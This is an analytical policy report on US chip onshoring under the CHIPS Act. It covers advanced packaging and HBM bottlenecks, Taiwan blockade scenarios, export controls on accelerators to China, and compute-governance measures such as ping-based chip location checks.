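TSMC is adding packaging capacity in Taiwan much sooner. Two plants in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan, began mass production in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi*. TSMC broke ground on the next phase in July. Taiwan's science minister, Wu Cheng-wen, said this phase would add three plants on about 90 hectares, but gave no opening dates. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes the area as becoming one of the world's largest advanced packaging bases.

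Not all of this space will go to AI accelerators. In December 2025 TrendForce, citing the Taiwanese site MoneyDJ, reported that one of the first two Chiayi plants would package chips for Apple and the other would focus on stacking logic dies. The Next Web says CoWoS has limited the supply of accelerators for two years, so TSMC has a strong reason to add lines wherever it can open them fastest. It began construction in Chiayi in 2024 and was in production about two years later, despite archaeological finds that delayed one building. TSMC started early work in Arizona in 2026 and may not start production there until the end of 2028.

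### Federal packaging research

Congress also told Commerce to set up a National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program to develop new packaging methods and help companies bring them into production. In January 2025 Commerce awarded $100 million each to Absolics for glass substrates, Applied Materials for silicon substrates, and Arizona State University for a method that spreads a chip's connections over a wider area.

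Four months later Commerce began to reconsider the awards in light of the new administration's priorities. GAO found that Commerce had paid one recipient $11.3 million for milestones completed by April 2025, then stopped paying. The recipient kept completing milestones until February 2026, when it stopped work on the project. Commerce terminated a second award in April 2026 before paying anything, and it has paid the third recipient nothing. In mid-July officials were still deciding whether to amend or cancel the two remaining awards. GAO does not say which recipient is which.

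The Department of Commerce has since offered research money to other companies. In July 2026, it announced preliminary "compute supply chain" awards totaling $874 million for seven of them. It must still review the companies before making final awards, and it will take a minority stake in each (Department of Commerce, 2026).

| Company | Maximum award | Research |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | $300 million | Optical connections placed next to AI processors |
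| Kepler | $245 million | A new class of AI memory |
| Multibeam | $140 million | Packaging that stacks and connects several chips |
| Extropic | $75 million | Processors that use natural heat fluctuations to compute |
| Thintronics | $50 million | Insulating layers for chip connections and packages |
| OBSIDIA Semiconductors | $34 million | Detection of counterfeit and malicious components |
| Aeluma | $30 million | Materials for lasers and light detectors in optical links |

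Half of the money would go to Kepler, Multibeam and Thintronics for work on memory or packaging. Their research may improve later accelerators, but the awards will not pay for an HBM plant or a CoWoS line.

### When could the United States finish an accelerator?

An accelerator needs all its parts, so the scarcest one sets the limit. Let L be the number of suitable logic dies made in the United States each month, H the number of HBM stacks, and P the number of accelerators that American plants can package. For a Blackwell accelerator, with two logic dies and eight stacks, the number finished entirely in the country cannot exceed

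min(L/2, H/8, P)

In December 2026, L/2 may be as high as 110,000 a month. But H is zero, and P is zero for accelerators that use CoWoS, so the result is zero, and another logic fab in Phoenix would not change it.

If American plants can import HBM, H is no longer a limit and the date depends on P. The earliest date is early 2028, when Amkor's plant opens, if that plant can do both steps of CoWoS. If it can do only the on-substrate step, the earliest date is when TSMC's plant opens, probably in late 2028. Both dates may be optimistic, because customers must test their products on a new line before they sell anything from it, and because Amkor, SK hynix and TSMC's first Arizona fab have all missed their original dates by about a year. Intel could package an EMIB design sooner, but nobody appears to have announced one.

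By then Blackwell will be an old product. Nvidia has published plans to release two more families, Rubin and Feynman, by 2028. The second Phoenix fab will be able to make Rubin's dies, but if Feynman needs a newer process, Phoenix won't be able to make its dies until the third fab is running.

Without imported stacks, the earliest date is the second half of 2029, when SK hynix plans to start production in Indiana. The plant will use DRAM still made in Korea to build HBM4E, the generation after HBM4. These stacks will go into accelerators newer than Blackwell, so the 2 and 8 in the formula may change.

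There is no announced date for an accelerator with American logic dies, DRAM and packaging, because Micron is the only company that plans to make DRAM for HBM in the United States and it has not scheduled an American plant to stack it. SK hynix has allowed about three years from groundbreaking to mass production at its Indiana plant. If Micron started a similar plant in early 2027 and built it at the same pace, the first such accelerator could appear in 2030.

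## Taiwan risk, competition with China and control over AI chips

### If China blockaded Taiwan

American officials have warned chip buyers about Taiwan for years. In secret briefings, they told executives from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and other companies that China was planning to take the island and that a blockade could cut off their supply, according to World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk* (2026). Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. According to the chart site Voronoi, the US imported $110 billion of Taiwanese AI chips in the year to November 2025, up from $6.8 billion in 2022.

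The case for onshoring as insurance depends on the premises that a blockade of Taiwan or a war over it would cut off the supply of most new accelerators, and that American plants would replace that supply.

There is good evidence that a blockade would cut off the supply of most new accelerators. China could do this without attacking a fab, because TSMC needs a great deal of electricity and Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. In war games run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, a blockaded Taiwan ran out of liquefied natural gas in under two weeks. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another think tank, found that a long restriction of gas supplies would halve grid capacity and force Taiwan to choose between powering hospitals and powering fabs. The newsletter Aroko, which describes both exercises, calls the 2026 war in Iran a preview because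 it disrupted gas from Qatar, which supplies about 28% of Taiwan's gas imports, and Taiwan had to look for other sellers.

American plants could not replace those accelerators today, because wafers from Phoenix would sit unpackaged until a packaging plant opened, in 2028 at the earliest. South Korea might be able to keep exporting HBM during a blockade of Taiwan, but SK hynix's newest stacks use base dies from TSMC, so a blockade could delay those too.

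Analysts also worry about other foreign inputs. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) lists ASML's lithography machines, helium, and the metals gallium and germanium. The machines are probably the smallest problem, since those already in Phoenix would keep running as long as ASML could send parts from the Netherlands. Qatar produces 34% of the world's helium and had to halt production during the Iran war, but the United States is a large producer itself. Gallium and germanium are harder to replace. Chinese companies supply nearly all of both, and Chinese germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. In a war, China would presumably cut off American buyers too, and moving fabs to Arizona would not solve that problem.

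The Phoenix fabs also depend on around 2,000 Taiwanese engineers and other staff, according to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). These workers make up roughly half of TSMC's workforce in Phoenix and would already be there if a blockade began, so the fabs could probably keep making chips with the processes they already use. But TSMC develops new processes in Taiwan and gets them working there first. After a year or two without that research, Phoenix would be falling behind.

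### What an 18-month stop would cost

A blockade of Taiwan would stop the supply of new accelerators, but those already in data centres would keep working. If the stock of compute would otherwise double every year, it would grow to 2^1.5, or about 2.83, times its original size in 18 months. With no new accelerators and no failures among the old ones, AI companies would still have the original stock, about 35% of what they would have had without the blockade.

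That would delay the largest training runs, although a company could move some accelerators from serving customers to training. The effect is far less drastic than one might expect from losing 90% of the world's advanced chips.

American plants would improve the figure only slightly at first. If the stock doubled in the year before the blockade, half of it arrived in that year. Suppose American plants had supplied a fifth of those new accelerators and kept up that pace. Over 18 months, they would add 15% to the stock that existed when the blockade began, leaving AI companies with 41% of what they would have had, instead of 35%.

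The plants would be more useful in a longer crisis. A war could destroy Taiwan's fabs, which a blockade might leave intact. TSMC began volume production in Phoenix more than four years after choosing the city, so fabs already running outside Taiwan would be the quickest way to rebuild the chip supply.

### The silicon shield

Some people in Taiwan fear that the Arizona plants make an attack more likely. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) credits the journalist Craig Addison with the idea of a "silicon shield", which holds that Taiwan's chips protect it because the rest of the world depends on them. China buys Taiwanese chips, which gives it a reason not to attack, and the United States has a reason to defend Taiwan. If Arizona could make those chips, the United States would have less reason to defend the island.

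Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick increased this fear in September 2025 by proposing that the United States and Taiwan each make half of the chips America needs. He argued that the United States could hardly protect Taiwan if it first had to get the necessary chips from there, and that it would still rely on Taiwan under an even split. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said that Taiwan had not discussed such a split and would not agree to one.

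The American target has since become 40%, but accounts differ on what that percentage measures. According to The Hilltop (2026), Lutnick said the goal was to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. The Stimson Center describes it as meeting 40% of American demand for advanced chips from domestic plants by the end of President Trump's term. In February 2026, Taiwan said that shifting 40% of its capacity was impossible.

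Others think American plants could strengthen the shield. The Stimson Center argues that large joint investments tie the two countries' interests together, though it also finds that the administration's forceful approach has made Taiwanese people trust the United States less. Cheng defended the January 2026 trade deal on similar grounds, calling the new plants an "extension and expansion" of Taiwan's industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Taiwan Denies US Deal Harms Economy as TSMC Builds Abroad* (2026).

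Taiwan's government has tried to protect the shield by keeping TSMC's newest processes at home, but it has changed how strictly it does so. Early in 2025 a minister dismissed such limits as "old-time rules", according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese govt clears TSMC to make 2nm chips abroad*. In March another minister confirmed that TSMC's American investment would be subject to an "N-1" rule, which requires fabs abroad to stay at least one generation behind, as TVBS News' *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC's U.S. investment* (2025) reported. By December the government was defending an "N-2" rule, which requires a two-generation gap, according to DIGITIMES's *TSMC's US expansion stirs security debate as Taiwan government reaffirms N-2 rule*.

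If each of TSMC's node names counts as a generation, the N-2 rule would let TSMC make N2 chips in Phoenix once it was producing A14 chips in Taiwan, but not yet A16 chips, which it also plans to make at its third Phoenix fab. A 2023 article from the Stimson Center warned that keeping the most advanced chips in Taiwan would weaken the whole rationale for onshoring. The lag matters less for accelerators than for phones, because Nvidia tends to use slightly older processes. Rubin, for example, uses N3, although TSMC already makes N2 chips in volume.

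Taiwan's "silicon shield", the US dependence on its chips that gives the United States a reason to defend it, has hardly weakened so far. US imports of Taiwanese AI chips have grown sixteenfold since 2022, and American plants cannot yet finish an accelerator, so a blockade would hurt the United States more now than when Congress passed the CHIPS Act. The dispute is about the 2030s, when American plants may be able to supply enough chips to get the country through a blockade. The United States would then have less need to prevent one.

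### Limits on expansion in China

The CHIPS Act includes rules meant to keep its money from helping China's chip industry. For ten years after an award, a company may not materially expand its production of advanced chips in China. Commerce's 2023 rule sets the limit at 5% of a plant's capacity. A recipient may expand an existing plant that makes older kinds of chip by up to 10%, and may build a new one if at least 85% of the output serves the Chinese market. Recipients also may not do joint research on sensitive technology with certain Chinese organisations or license it to them. Commerce can demand the whole award back from a company that breaks these terms. The tax credit has a similar ten-year limit.

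The CHIPS Act's limits matter most to TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix, which all have plants in China. The limits are a condition of accepting the Act's funding, and they do not restrict chip sales to Chinese customers.

Federal export controls restrict those sales whether or not a company has a subsidy, and they cover chipmaking machines as well as accelerators. The United States has required licences to sell certain advanced chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds, and a January 2026 rule let officials consider licences case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 belongs to Hopper, the chip family before Blackwell.

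Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the third quarter of 2026 and has since stopped shipping them (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). On 3 December, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

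Chinese companies have also been renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres. A Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American customers, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

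Congress may restrict exports further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leaders of both chambers have agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, and the Chip Security Act would require checks on where exported chips end up. Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last one needed, backed all three on 3 December. China's government had denounced them in July as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

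### Does it matter where the fab is?

China makes far fewer accelerators than Nvidia sells. Huawei designs the best-known Chinese accelerators, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, produces their dies. SMIC cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so it uses older ones that take more steps and tend to spoil more dies. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026. Nvidia shipped at least 3 million Blackwell accelerators in the first four quarters of Blackwell sales, and each was more powerful than Huawei's best.

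Memory may be an even tighter limit for China. The United States has restricted HBM exports to China since December 2024. Huawei has announced HBM of its own, and CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, has been working on HBM3, which is older than the memory in Blackwell.

Export policy can therefore change China's supply quickly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper accelerators in a single quarter. At about $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 accelerators, or 40% of Kessler's figure for Huawei's output in all of 2025.

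American companies already buy most of the AI chips that TSMC makes, and a Blackwell die from Phoenix goes into the same products as one from Taiwan. American plants therefore give the United States more compute only if they add to the world's supply instead of replacing Taiwanese output. They may well add to it, because TSMC cannot meet demand, but extra dies are of little use while packaging and HBM are scarce. TechSpot reports that projects under way should raise US capacity by about 50% by 2030, but that the United States would still have only about 10% of global output because other countries are building too.

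Where chips are made would matter in a Taiwan crisis, because Huawei's supply chain is mostly in China. If the United States had ten times as much compute as China, and a blockade stopped American growth for 18 months while Chinese compute kept doubling every year, the American lead would shrink to about three and a half to one. This is the best competitive argument for domestic plants, but as with the Taiwan argument, the plants would help only if the necessary packaging lines and memory were also available.

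### What domestic plants add to compute governance

Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for compute governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but training a frontier model takes thousands of physical chips in buildings that use enormous amounts of power. Governments can find those buildings, count the chips and stop some buyers from getting them. Control is easier because only a few companies can make advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could use compute to see who is developing powerful models, steer resources towards beneficial projects and enforce rules, but they warn that such control could invade privacy and concentrate power.

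Onshoring would make parts of this easier. American inspectors could enter a plant in Arizona without another government's permission and count accelerators as they left the packaging line. Until packaging plants open there, inspectors could count only wafers, which would be much less exact because yields vary. In an emergency, the government could also decide who gets the output. Presidents have used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to put federal orders first at American factories, but they have no such power over a fab in Taiwan.

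The United States already has power over TSMC's Taiwanese fabs for most other purposes, because its export rules cover many chips made abroad with American technology and TSMC relies on American equipment and software. Fabs and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted accelerator unless they have specific grounds to treat it otherwise. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule gives these companies fewer ways to overcome that presumption when Commerce has not approved the chip's designer.

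This check exists partly because dies made by TSMC ended up at Huawei. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei accelerator and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC then stopped supplying the customer it suspected of passing the dies on. A fab in Arizona could have filled the same order, because preventing such sales depends on whether the fab knows who its customer is.

### Location checks

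The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department, within a year of the law taking effect, to make exporters use a method of detecting diverted accelerators. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three such methods: inspections of data centres, statements by companies, and signals ("pings") from the chips.

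A ping check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without copying the key. The check depends on the chip's design and software, which Nvidia controls regardless of where TSMC makes the die.

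The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that they could do it. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its accelerators to adopt tracking software, as Faisal reported. As of 4 December Congress had not passed the defence bill.

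Nvidia has objected to "kill switches" and back doors that could disable its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds that the bill must not be interpreted as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The bill could therefore help officials find smuggled accelerators but would not let them turn any off. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, instead criticizes the committee's version for allowing "periodic" inspections, because an operator that knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. Rehman prefers inspections at random or on very short notice.

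### Could more plants make AI harder to govern?

Compute governance relies on having few chipmakers to monitor, and the CHIPS Act pays for more plants. TSMC's Arizona fabs do little to complicate monitoring, because they add no new company and are in a country with strong inspection powers. The awards to Intel and Samsung could complicate it more, because if either became a strong rival to TSMC, accelerator designers would have another supplier and regulators would have another set of customer records to check. Both companies would still be subject to American export controls.

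People who want AI development to slow down have another reason to object, because subsidising accelerators could increase their supply and speed up progress. The Act has probably had little such effect so far, since dies made in Phoenix must compete with those made in Taiwan for scarce packaging and memory. The effect will grow if the plants planned for Arizona and Indiana open on time. Neither the grants nor the tax credit depends on how anyone uses the accelerators.
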